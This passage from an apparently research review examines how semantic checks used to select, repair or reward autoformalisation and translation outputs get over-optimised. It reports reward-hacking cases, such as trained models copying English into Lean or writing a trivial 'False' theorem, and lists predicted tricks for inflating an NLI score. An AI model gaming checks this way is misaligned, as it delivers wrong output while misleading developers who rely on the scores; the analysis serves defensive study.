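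The harm comes from texts that the model cannot translate. For example, a model might always translate 50 of 100 undergraduate problems correctly and the other 50 incorrectly. The weaker checker accepts 78.59% of correct ProofNet translations. With one attempt per problem, it would accept about 39 right translations and 10 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted translations would be right. If the model had eight attempts per problem and the system kept the first accepted one, the checker would accept nearly all 50 right ones but also about 42 wrong ones, and only 54% would be right. The system would deliver more correct translations than before, but a pass would be very weak evidence that a translation is correct.

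Huang and colleagues responded by keeping the consistency check out of selection when they evaluated their models. They took the first candidate that compiled and ran the check only on that one, so extra attempts did not create extra chances for the check to be wrong. However, they used the check as part of the training reward.

### What happened to reward models under pressure?

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by taking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as well.

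The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the distribution of answers away from the original model's, using a standard quantity called KL divergence, in units called nats. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

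where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial gain and β the later damage, and the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data withstood more optimisation before failing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise any faster.

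Gao and colleagues note that independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because under such noise the true value would have kept rising with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to how the proxies score unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Their gold standard was a model, so the experiment leaves out the ways human raters can be fooled.

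Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in direct methods and in selection among finished answers.

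One gap in the 2022 results was how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by a 70-billion-parameter gold model and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their law is that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√ min(log M, K)

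where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, further optimisation brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, more data buys only a little more room. Doubling the gain takes about four times the logarithm, which means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.

The law describes reward models trained on comparisons from the task itself. The NLI model in the roundtrip system was trained on general English sentence pairs, few of which are very relevant to statutes and back-translated formulas. If the law applies here at all, it suggests that the score can be optimised only a little before it fails.

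Gui and colleagues found a more reassuring result when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation, where three of the models did worse with every increase in the number of candidates. With one of these three, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17.1 percentage points. A fourth model did best with two candidates and was 5.9 points worse with 32.

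Code generation is the task most like autoformalisation, since a program can also look right and run but not do what the text asked for. The paper does not establish what the bad programs had in common, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Gui and colleagues also tested what happens when a scorer lacks part of what it should judge. They had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline as the number of candidates grew. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower with 256. This decline largely disappeared when they put a placeholder where the question had been, so the missing question may not be the whole cause. The change of format apparently affected the model's scoring too.

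*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics. It argues that the strong form is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The results with 32 candidates do not refute this, because they cover only mild optimisation. They do show that the strong form is not the default at that level, and that a developer with enough outputs of known quality can find where a particular score starts to fail within the tested range.

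### How could the NLI score rise while the formula stays wrong?

The NLI model does not receive the formula as input, so any change that brings the English closer to the statute can raise the score. The following ways to raise it are predictions from the system's design, listed roughly from least to most effort.

- **Try the back-translation again.** The system could describe the same formula several times and keep the version with the highest score. The formula would not change at all.
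- **Reword the English.** One of the existing repair operations rewrites only the back-translation. In the fire-hose example, adding the word "unprotected" would bring the English closer to the rule, but the formula would still lack that condition.
- **Copy the statute.** Word overlap can mislead an NLI model, so borrowed wording would raise the score. Feedback about a low score would have to describe how the back-translation differs from the original rule, and the model could copy the rule's wording from there.
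- **Trim the style.** As Amrollahi and colleagues found, back-translations tend to repeat the names of predicates word for word, which makes them longer than the statute. The NLI model often treats the extra words as extra conditions, even when the formula is faithful. Tidier English would raise the scores of right and wrong formulas alike.
- **Fill the gap from memory.** A language model has probably read many traffic laws in training. Given a formula for the school-bus rule without the signal, it might write the familiar rule with the signal included.
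- **Hide the sentence in a name.** A formula could use a single predicate called "drives over unprotected hose without consent". Its back-translation would be excellent, but a solver treats the name as an arbitrary label and could not connect it to any other rule about hoses or consent.

Amrollahi and colleagues already block the last route with a fixed schema meant to give each predicate a single concept. As a similar precaution, Huang and colleagues strip comments from each Lean translation before the consistency check, so a model cannot pass by quoting the problem in a comment.

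The solver would catch some of the other tricks if it stayed in the loop alongside the NLI score. For example, the back-translation of the shortened school-bus formula might mention the signal even though the formula omits it. Re-formalisation should then produce a formula that includes the signal, and the solver would find that the two formulas differ.

This protection weakens as the English gets closer to the statute's wording. If the back-translation is a copy of the original rule, the system is translating the same sentence twice. A model that dropped the signal the first time may well drop it again, in which case the two formulas would match. Optimising the NLI score could therefore make the solver's verdict less reliable too.

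### How much pressure do three repair rounds exert?

Three repairs after the initial attempt give at most four candidates. For the best of n candidates, the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1) / n

with the natural logarithm. For four candidates this is 0.64 nats, for 1,000 it is 5.9 and for 60,000 about 10. By this measure, a repair loop of three rounds applies very little pressure. A flaw that occurs in one candidate in 1,000 would turn up among four candidates only 0.4% of the time.

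The comparison understates the risk of repair because it assumes that the system draws its candidates blindly. A repair prompt includes an explanation of what was wrong with the previous attempt. If the explanation is that the English lacks certain words, the next attempt will probably contain them, and a shortcut that was rare among blind samples becomes likely. Similarly, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

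If a check is often wrong, repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass even when the check doesn't guide them. At the 79.68% specificity measured on ProofNet, and assuming independent decisions, at least one of four wrong translations would pass about 60% of the time. At 92.22% specificity, the figure is 28%. Three rounds are therefore few enough that rare blind spots are unimportant, but too many for a weak check to be safe.

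Training can go much further, because it changes how often the flaw occurs. An idealised form of reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments, multiplies the probability of each output by exp(b × reward), where b is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a text is so hard that only the flawed output earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and that the model originally produces the flawed output one time in 1,000. The model would produce it 52% of the time at b = 7 and 96% of the time at b = 10.

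A model that always produced this flaw would have a KL divergence from the original of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, more than ten times the figure for four candidates. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Huang and colleagues left it out when they trained their translation models, partly to save computation, so only the reward and the length of training limited how far the models could move.

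## What happens when a semantic score becomes a training reward?

Training on a semantic score has improved translations in some experiments and ruined them in others. In autoformalisation, the clearest failures came from rewarding a single check. Two systems that required both the Lean compiler and a model judge to accept an output did better, although much of the evidence for their gains comes from other model judges.

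These experiments all use versions of the same training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for each text, between four and sixteen in the systems described here, and each output gets a reward. Training then makes outputs that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

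The division makes a noisy score more dangerous. Suppose eight translations of a statement are equally faithful, but their scores differ by about 0.01 because of their wording. After the division, these differences count as much as differences of 0.5 in a group where some translations are right and others wrong. Random noise averages out over many texts, but if one style of wording reliably scores a little higher, the model learns that style.

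### Rewarding similarity alone

Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, translated English into Lean and back, using a separate model for each direction. The reward was the similarity between the original and the back-translation, which a third model calculated from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The reward did not use the compiler.

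The first translator, a small model with 2 billion parameters, learned from about 75,000 pairs of English and Lean statements, then trained on the reward with 7,700 further statements while the back-translator stayed fixed. Shebzukhov tested it on 700 unseen statements from the same collection and on PutnamBench, 660 problems from an undergraduate competition. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 is perfect.

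| Translator | Unseen statements | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before the reward | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| 2 billion parameters, after the reward | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9 billion parameters, no reward | 0.585 | 0.548 |

The gain was largest on the easiest statements, at 0.208, and fell to 0.126 on the hardest. Shebzukhov suggests that the model writes worse Lean for hard problems and that the back-translator struggles to interpret it, which makes the reward less informative.

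These figures cannot show that the Lean improved, because the same score, computed with the same back-translator, was used for both reward and evaluation. Shebzukhov also found that when the Lean closely resembled ordinary language, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original statement word for word, which earned a perfect reward however bad the Lean was. The back-translator never receives the original statement, so the wording most likely reached it through the Lean text.

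On the unseen statements, training created a large group of scores above 0.8, a range the earlier model had barely reached. On PutnamBench, the scores moved up together without a new cluster at the top. Shebzukhov therefore considers the PutnamBench gain of 0.139 more trustworthy. The even shift suggests that echoes account for only part of the rise. But scores on both sets would also rise if the model had only learned to write Lean that this back-translator paraphrases well.

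The paper's other measure is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference translations. It rose only from 0.680 to 0.691, which Shebzukhov takes to confirm that training did not significantly damage the model's ability to formalise. This is weak evidence, because the model predicts only the next piece of Lean when given the correct text up to that point, so the test never covers a translation the model has written by itself. The semantic score stopped measuring meaning at least in the cases where the model produced echoes. We don't know whether the translations became better or worse, since the experiment didn't measure how many compiled or what people thought of them.

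### What happened without the compiler, or without the judge?

Huang and colleagues built FormaRL, which gives a translation a reward of 1 if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. To test whether both checks were necessary, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each check alone and with both, then evaluated the resulting models on the 371 problems in ProofNet.

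| Reward | Compiled | Judged consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% |

Without the compiler, the model learned to copy English sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted about three quarters of these answers, although its instructions were to reject any formal statement that was empty or "in a weird format". Only one of the 371 answers compiled. Without the judge, the model learned to write the same short theorem for every problem, with "False" as the statement and the placeholder "sorry" as the proof.

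Training made both models' translations worse, as well as undermining the measurement of their quality. The original model passed both checks on 1.62% of its translations, but after training on either check alone, no translations passed both.

Copying has also appeared in translation between human languages. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX, a model that rates translations from −25 to 0, and gave it no human translation to compare against the output. When MetricX was the only reward, models ended up repeating the source sentence in some language directions. Its weakness was easy to see before training. On an English-to-Chinese example, it gave an English paraphrase −3.08 and a Korean translation −2.36, both close to the top of the scale.

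Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. One matches words in the source with words in the translation to catch omissions and additions. The other identifies the output's language and gives the lowest score to any output in the wrong language. Copied words still passed the first check because they match the source perfectly, and the language detector often missed sentences that mixed two languages. The team therefore added a tool that masks the foreign parts before the other checks run. With the full reward, their model beat LLaMAX, one of the strongest open translation models, by a large margin across 1,414 language directions.

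The combined rewards worked because each check caught failures that the other missed. The compiler rejects copied English that a lenient judge would accept, and the judge rejects "False", which compiles. A penalty for moving too far from the original model does not explain the difference, since Shebzukhov used one and still found echoes, whereas FormaRL used no such penalty.

Even with two checks, a translation can compile and look plausible but be wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example from the model trained on both checks. The problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant.

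The Lean version gets both assumptions wrong. Instead of assuming that the function's imaginary part is constant, it assumes that whenever the function takes the same value at two points, its imaginary parts at those points are equal, which is true of every function. It also assumes that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem holds trivially and has no bearing on the original problem. The judge may have rejected this translation, but the error is much harder to spot than a copied sentence.

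### Did the translations improve, or only the verdicts?

FormaRL reports large gains. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet, and from 2.4% to 9.6% on 1,000 problems from uproof, a new collection that Huang and colleagues took from 14 mathematics textbooks. Training used only 859 problems, without reference translations. The same model trained in the ordinary way on 25,200 translated examples reached 18.87% on ProofNet and 7.5% on uproof. Uproof is the fairer test because the 859 training problems came from ProofNet and miniF2F.

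A translation counted as accurate if it compiled and a judge found it consistent. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 in most training runs and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the evaluation. Changing the judge removes one source of inflated scores, but a model could still learn to produce inaccurate translations that both judges accept.

To look for such tricks, Huang and colleagues had people review about 100 translations from their own trained model and about 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing translator that had learned from 243,000 examples without their reward. The table covers only translations that compiled.

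| System | Correct according to people | Correct according to the judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
| Model trained with FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

The judge overrated the trained model and RAutoformalizer by almost the same amount. If the trained model had learned to fool judges, the judge should have overrated it by more, so Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. The judge's percentages are too high, but its estimate of the improvement, 13.0 points, is close to the 13.8 points found by human raters.

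This is good evidence against a large failure but weaker evidence against small ones, because with about 100 translations per system, the 13.8-point lead has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The comparison also used the same judge as the evaluation, so it would not reveal a pattern in the translations that only DeepSeek-V3 scored too highly.

A comparison of three judges addresses that gap. It used a different trained model, based on DeepSeek-Math-7B, and again compared it with RAutoformalizer.

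| Judge | Lead on ProofNet | Lead on uproof |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 points | 2.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.2 points | 0.3 points |

The lead is smallest under DeepSeek-V3, the usual training judge. A model that had learned that judge's weaknesses would show its largest lead there. But the gain on unfamiliar problems depends heavily on the judge, and a gain of 0.3 points on uproof amounts to three problems out of 1,000.

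Huang and colleagues also tried the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the reward. With one attempt per uproof problem, the resulting model scored 11.7%, compared with 9.6% for the model trained with DeepSeek-V3. The weaker judge also did the evaluation, so this lead doesn't establish that it is the better reward. The model scored higher because its translations compiled more often. Of the translations that compiled, 41% passed the judge, compared with 52% for the other model. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with DeepSeek-V3 led by 33.6% to 31.3%.

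### How independent was the evaluation of ReForm?

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a formal statement, criticise it and rewrite it if necessary, all within one response. The models first learned from 447,508 worked examples generated by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and then went through reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems. The final statement earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and if CriticLean-14B, a judge specialised in Lean translations, rated it faithful. Each criticism earned its own reward if Qwen3-235B rated it accurate.

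The main evaluation used Qwen3-235B as the judge. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning, the same version without it, and Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B, the best earlier system of that size. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition.

| Test set | Goedel | ReForm without reinforcement learning | Full ReForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 81.1% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
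| ProofNet | 47.3% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| PutnamBench | 42.9% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Average | 49.5% | 56.7% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about half of the 14.8-point lead over Goedel. The rest comes from the worked examples and from criticising and rewriting. The average somewhat overstates the effect of the reward, because the 16.7-point gain on AIME amounts to only five problems. On the other three sets, the reward added 4.6 points on average.

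Over 400 training steps, the reward rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and accuracy on PutnamBench, as judged by Qwen3-235B, rose from 47% to 57%. Accuracy showed no late fall like the one Gao and colleagues found, even though ReForm was trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

If the models learned to satisfy CriticLean in particular, their lead over Goedel should be wider under CriticLean than under Qwen3-235B. It is wider for the 8-billion-parameter model (18.0 points compared with 14.8) but narrower for the 32-billion-parameter model (16.7 compared with 22.6).

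The smaller model's wider lead comes entirely from AIME, where CriticLean accepted four more of its translations than Qwen3-235B did. On the other three sets, the smaller model's average lead was 12.9 points under CriticLean and 13.1 under Qwen3-235B. The results show no consistent sign that either model exploited the judge that rewarded it.

However, both judges had been used in training. Chen and colleagues call CriticLean an independent judge when they present its results, although it had supplied the main reward. Qwen3-235B had produced the worked examples, checked them and rewarded the criticisms. Both judges also used the same instructions, so a flaw that both missed could have spread through training and gone unnoticed in the evaluation.

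Removing the reward for criticisms left the scores on miniF2F and ProofNet unchanged but lowered the PutnamBench score from 57.3% to 52.1%. Qwen3-235B provided both the reward and the judgements behind these scores, so some of the 5.2 points gained with the reward could reflect closer agreement with that model's judgements.

The human check is therefore the most valuable evidence. Annotators found 86.1% of the smaller model's translations correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, while the judge, Qwen3-235B, had accepted 87.7% and 65.6%. The judge's overall acceptance rate after training was within four points of the annotators' on both sets, so a large loss of accuracy in its scores is unlikely, but the totals could be similar even if the judge and annotators disagreed about individual translations. The annotators also did not rate Goedel or the version without reinforcement learning, so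 the evidence that the reward improved the translations comes from model judges.

### When one metric both selects and evaluates

Machine translation research shows more clearly how evaluation goes wrong, because the field regularly collects human ratings. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where a system's output is evaluated with the same metric that shaped it, or a related one.

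The main experiment selected among translations without training the model. The model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and the system kept the one most similar to the others on average, as scored by COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. The baseline was the model's ordinary output.

| Metric | Ordinary output | Selected with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
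| BLEURT (neural) | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| BLEU (shared words) | 44.46 | 40.21 |
| chrF (shared characters) | 43.23 | 39.75 |

BLEU and chrF measure overlap with a human translation. A drop in these scores does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier human evaluations in which selecting translations with metrics like COMET generally improved them. The translations may therefore have improved, even though COMET exaggerates the gain and has become a less reliable measure of their quality.

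The exaggeration can be large. COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even where chrF had not changed. Without interference, a difference of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual competition for translation systems. Tower-v2, an entry that used COMET for selection, came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in human evaluation.

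Evaluating with a different metric, the usual remedy, did not work well because neural metrics tend to be trained on similar data and make similar errors. Selecting outputs with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less. For comparisons that involved Tower-v2, switching from COMET to MetricX or xCOMET would not have improved agreement with human rankings, which was 0.828 for COMET, 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for xCOMET on a scale up to 1.

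Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses the scores of several other metrics to predict what the COMET score would have been without interference. The corrected score also reached 0.828 overall, and was slightly ahead, 0.685 to 0.678, when the comparison was limited to strong systems.

Averaging several metrics may not be enough either. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the automatic ranking combined three families of evaluation methods for most language pairs. This result does not by itself prove that tuning on metrics caused the gap.

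Interference was milder when a metric only chose the training examples. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, picked either at random or by a metric. Examples picked by CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no human translation, improved the model's scores on all nine metrics. BLEU, which was not used to pick the examples, rose from 21.70 to 26.16, so the benefit of filtering looks real. But each metric tended to favour the model trained on the examples it had picked, which made it hard to tell which filter was best.

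Some developers of autoformalisation systems now use different models for these jobs. *MathForm* (2026) uses QwQ-32B to choose training data, gpt-oss-20b for the reward and gpt-oss-120b for the evaluation. QwQ-32B was chosen from a different family than the model that generated the data, because judges may give higher scores to output from their own family. The paper also compares all three judges with human labels on 200 translations. However, the reward and evaluation models still come from the same family and, given the results for COMET and BLEURT, errors they share could inflate the reported gains.

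### An NLI score as the only reward

None of these systems rewarded an NLI score, the kind of score that Amrollahi and colleagues kept out of their repair loop. The closest test, on a different task, is *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), in which Abichandani, Chong and colleagues tried to make agents that use software tools behave the same way each time they face the same situation. They ran an agent repeatedly on each task and used NLI to compare two runs' actions at each step. The disagreement was 0 if the actions entailed each other, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 otherwise. A small network learned to predict the total future disagreement, with later steps counting for less, and GRPO rewarded the agent for keeping that total low.

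The reward does not depend on success, so an agent that always failed in the same way would get the best possible score. Yet average task progress rose in all eight combinations of model and test set, and it varied less between runs in seven of them.

In the eighth combination, variation relative to average progress rose. Abichandani and colleagues traced this to a task on which the agent had begun to fail more often, reducing its average progress from 0.375 to 0.125. They acknowledge that the reward may reinforce unsuccessful behaviour. In another combination, the reward cut disagreement by more than half, from 0.672 to 0.317, while progress barely changed, from 0.557 to 0.562.

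Abichandani and colleagues attribute the lack of a collapse to the agents' initial ability to do part of the work. Training changed their behaviour only locally, so they never reached the strategy of always giving the same useless answer. The reward for a weaker agent, they expect, would also have to include correctness. This fits the results in autoformalisation, where the model that learned to copy English had started with almost no ability to write valid Lean.

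The design of the evaluation makes the result less reassuring. Each test set had only eight tasks, each run eight times, and the comparison included only tasks on which every model of the same size had made some progress. If training had taught an agent to fail a task completely on every run, that task would have been excluded from the results. A developer who rewards a translator with an NLI score should therefore keep every text in the evaluation, including those that the trained model no longer translates at all.

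## What happens when a semantic score steers repair?

If a repair loop can stop only when a semantic check accepts the translation, the check's pass rate will rise whether or not the translations improve. In one controlled comparison, it rose by about 20 percentage points, while the pass rate from an independent judge rose by about 2. Repair can also do harm when no one is trying to raise a score, because every check sometimes rejects a correct translation, and the rewriting that follows may introduce an error.

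### A loop with a semantic gate

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes Sage, a system that translates competition problems into Lean. A language model writes a first draft, either in one pass (the monolithic version) or in four steps (the decomposed version). In the four steps, the model works out the goal, splits the problem into definitions, hypotheses and a conclusion, writes the Lean code and tidies the file.

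A rater, also a language model, then grades the draft on seven scales, and the draft must reach the cutoff on all of them. For example, it must score 4 out of 4 for semantic match and contain no wrongly translated components. Some of the scales concern style, so a draft that defines a concept from scratch when Lean's library already has it can fail even if its meaning is right.

If the draft fails the rater or the compiler, a corrector rewrites it, for up to five rounds. The corrector receives the first few compiler errors, along with the rater's grades, reasons and proposed improved draft. Its instructions put meaning ahead of compilation, because a model given only compiler errors often removes them by deleting a hypothesis.

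One model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes, rates and corrects the translations. For the evaluation, Hirtz and colleagues used a model from another family, Gemma4-31B, as the judge. They counted a translation as successful only if it compiled and the judge approved it four times out of four.

The main comparison used 300 problems, each supplied with an informal proof. The table gives the share of translations that compiled, and the share that compiled and passed the judge or the gate.

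| Version | Feedback in the loop | Compiled | Independent judge | Sage's gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | None | 73.0% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| Monolithic | Compiler | 96.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| Monolithic | Compiler and gate | 97.3% | 76.3% | 96.3% |
| Decomposed | None | 68.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| Decomposed | Compiler | 95.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Decomposed | Compiler and gate | 96.0% | 77.3% | 93.7% |

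Compiler feedback produced most of the improvement, raising the independent judge's figure by at least 20 points. Adding the gate raised the gate's own pass rate by another 23.0 points in the monolithic version and 19.0 in the decomposed one, but raised the judge's figure by only 2.0 and 2.3 points. Those smaller gains amount to six or seven problems out of 300. Three or four more translations also compiled, so the gain in meaning may be even smaller.

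Before the gate entered the loop, its totals were within about a point of the judge's. Afterwards they were 20.0 and 16.4 points apart, so a difference in strictness alone does not explain the gap. Hirtz and colleagues mark the gate's column as the loop's optimisation target and use the independent judge as their main measure.

### Why does the gate's pass rate rise anyway?

The loop keeps the first draft that the gate accepts, and repeated attempts raise the pass rate of any fallible check.

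Suppose 73.3% of drafts pass at once and the others get up to four rewrites, none better than the original. If the gate accepts each rewrite with a probability of 40%, then 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the rejected problems eventually pass, and the overall pass rate is 96.5%. Sage's actual pass rate was 96.3%. Its rewrites may have been better than the originals, but repeated attempts could have produced nearly the same pass rate without any improvement.

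Some of these late passes would be correct drafts that the rater wrongly rejected at first and accepted once they were reworded. Others would be wrong drafts that the rater eventually accepted. Sage's gate makes both kinds of mistake. Hirtz and colleagues ran it on two public collections of labelled translations. Their precision and recall figures imply that it rejected about 9% of the faithful translations in one collection and 19% in the other, and caught about 76% and 92% of the unfaithful ones, respectively.

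Exploitation may also have contributed. The corrector receives the rater's proposed draft, and the same model grades the result, so copying that draft is an easy way to pass. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the stopping rule.

Either way, the gate lost much of its value as a measurement. In the monolithic version, it accepted 289 of the 300 final translations, of which the independent judge approved at most 229. The judge's verdicts showed no drop in quality. The gap between gate and judge was also smaller with better models. In the decomposed version with the gate, it was 22.0 points for the older Qwen3-32B and 10.0 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

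### Where the gate seems to have helped

Sage's gate did better when the system had no proofs to work from. Adding it to the decomposed version with compiler feedback raised the share of problems that the independent judge passed from 42.7% to 50.3%, a gain of 23 problems, although slightly fewer translations compiled.

Hirtz and colleagues argue that even 50.3% is too low, because the judge penalises legitimate translations. Nearly all the problems are questions, such as "find the x for which x + 5 = 0". If Sage has a proof, it can put the answer into the statement and write that −5 + 5 = 0; otherwise it writes the open statement that there is an x for which x + 5 = 0. The judge's instructions, taken from earlier work, include examples that favour translations containing the answer. By the team's classification, 76.8% of the 138 Sage translations that the judge rejected were faithful open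 statements marked down mainly for omitting the answer.

The monolithic version with the gate scored higher, at 55.3%, but 70.9% of its translations contained a guessed answer, compared with 2.7% of Sage's. The judge cited a false mathematical claim in 80.6% of its rejections of monolithic translations.

The complaint about the judge is plausible, but Qwen3.6-27B, the model that runs Sage, did the classification, and leaving the answer open is sometimes a real defect, as the paper explains. For example, "Determine all x with property P" can become "there is a set containing exactly the x with property P", which a prover can establish in one line by naming that set, without solving the problem.

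Both decomposed versions leave answers open, so the bias should affect them in much the same way, and the rise of 7.6 points is probably real. The bias does not explain the gap in the comparison with proofs, because about 90% of the decomposed version's translations there contained the answer.

Human ratings would be stronger evidence, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected some in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*. Their translator, ATF, calls the Lean compiler and a semantic check as it writes, and may stop only when both accept. The semantic check uses two language models that must agree. Three experts rated translations by ATF and by Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B, the strongest earlier system, on 100 problems from each of three test sets.

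| Test set | ATF's lead according to its own check | ATF's lead according to people |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath-Lite | 9.1 points | 3 points |
| ProverBench | 10.1 points | 4 points |
| CombiBench | 29.1 points | 27 points |

Human judges also put ATF ahead every time, but on two sets they found less than half the reported lead, and 3 or 4 points on 100 problems could be chance. The result on CombiBench is solid. People judged 49% of ATF's translations of its combinatorics problems correct, against 22% of Goedel's. Part of this gap is because many more of ATF's translations compiled, but even among those that compiled, more of ATF's were correct, at 54% against 37%.

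The experts did not rate a version of ATF without the semantic check, so their ratings cannot isolate the check's effect. Removing the check lowered the CombiBench score from 65.4% to 41.7%, but the check itself produced those scores. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as Sage's. ATF was also trained on successful runs that the check had approved, so the results mix the effects of training and repair.

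In a separate test, the ATF check rejected 40% of correct statements. A repair loop can evidently produce good translations despite many false alarms, at least on problems where most first drafts are wrong.

### How does a false alarm damage a correct translation?

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, worked out how imperfect checks can turn a correct formal text into an incorrect one. Their system has eight checks. Four use the theorem prover's output to detect problems such as syntax and type errors. Three use a language model to compare the formal text with its source, checking whether each symbol stands for something in the source, whether each statement is faithful and whether every claim is present. The last assesses the chain of reasoning using both prover errors and a language model's judgement.

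The loop holds on to a current version and asks for revisions, at most five times. A revision replaces the current version in any of these cases:

- It passes every check.
- It gets further with the prover, even if the judges raise new objections.
- It does equally well with the prover, removes at least one of the judges' objections and adds none.

The first theorem concerns the effect of adding a check. Let w be the share of problems on which the loop returns an output that passes but is wrong, and c the share on which it returns one that passes and is right. The new check rejects a fraction f of those right outputs and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. The new share of passing but wrong outputs, w′, then satisfies

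m × w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c × f

If w = 10%, c = 70%, f = 10% and m = 30%, the new share lies between 3% and 17%, so an extra check can raise it. This happens when the check rejects a right output and the loop then accepts a wrong one. A check without false alarms (f = 0) can never raise w. The theorem assumes that the loop would go through the same sequence of candidates with or without the new check, but in practice the check's feedback changes what the model writes next.

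The second theorem concerns breaks, where a revision turns a correct version into an incorrect one. At any step,

P(break) ≤ r × (α₀ + Σ α_z q_z + β)

Here r is the share of problems on which a correct version is still under revision. The terms in brackets are the routes by which a bad revision can replace it:

- **No check covers the change.** α₀ is the probability of an incorrect revision through a kind of change that no judge compares with the source, for example because the judges cannot extract the statement from the code.
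- **The checks miss it.** α_z is the probability of an incorrect revision through a change of type z, such as an added premise, and q_z is the probability that every check meant to catch it stays silent.
- **Progress with the prover outweighs a warning.** β is the probability that the loop keeps an incorrect revision because the prover likes it better.

The β route is possible only if "correct" refers to meaning alone. If a correct version must also satisfy the prover, no revision can get further than it has, so none can replace it on those grounds.

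Over the whole run, the share of problems that start correct and end incorrect is at most the share whose first draft is correct but fails some check, because the loop returns a draft unchanged if it passes every check.

### How often do correct outputs break?

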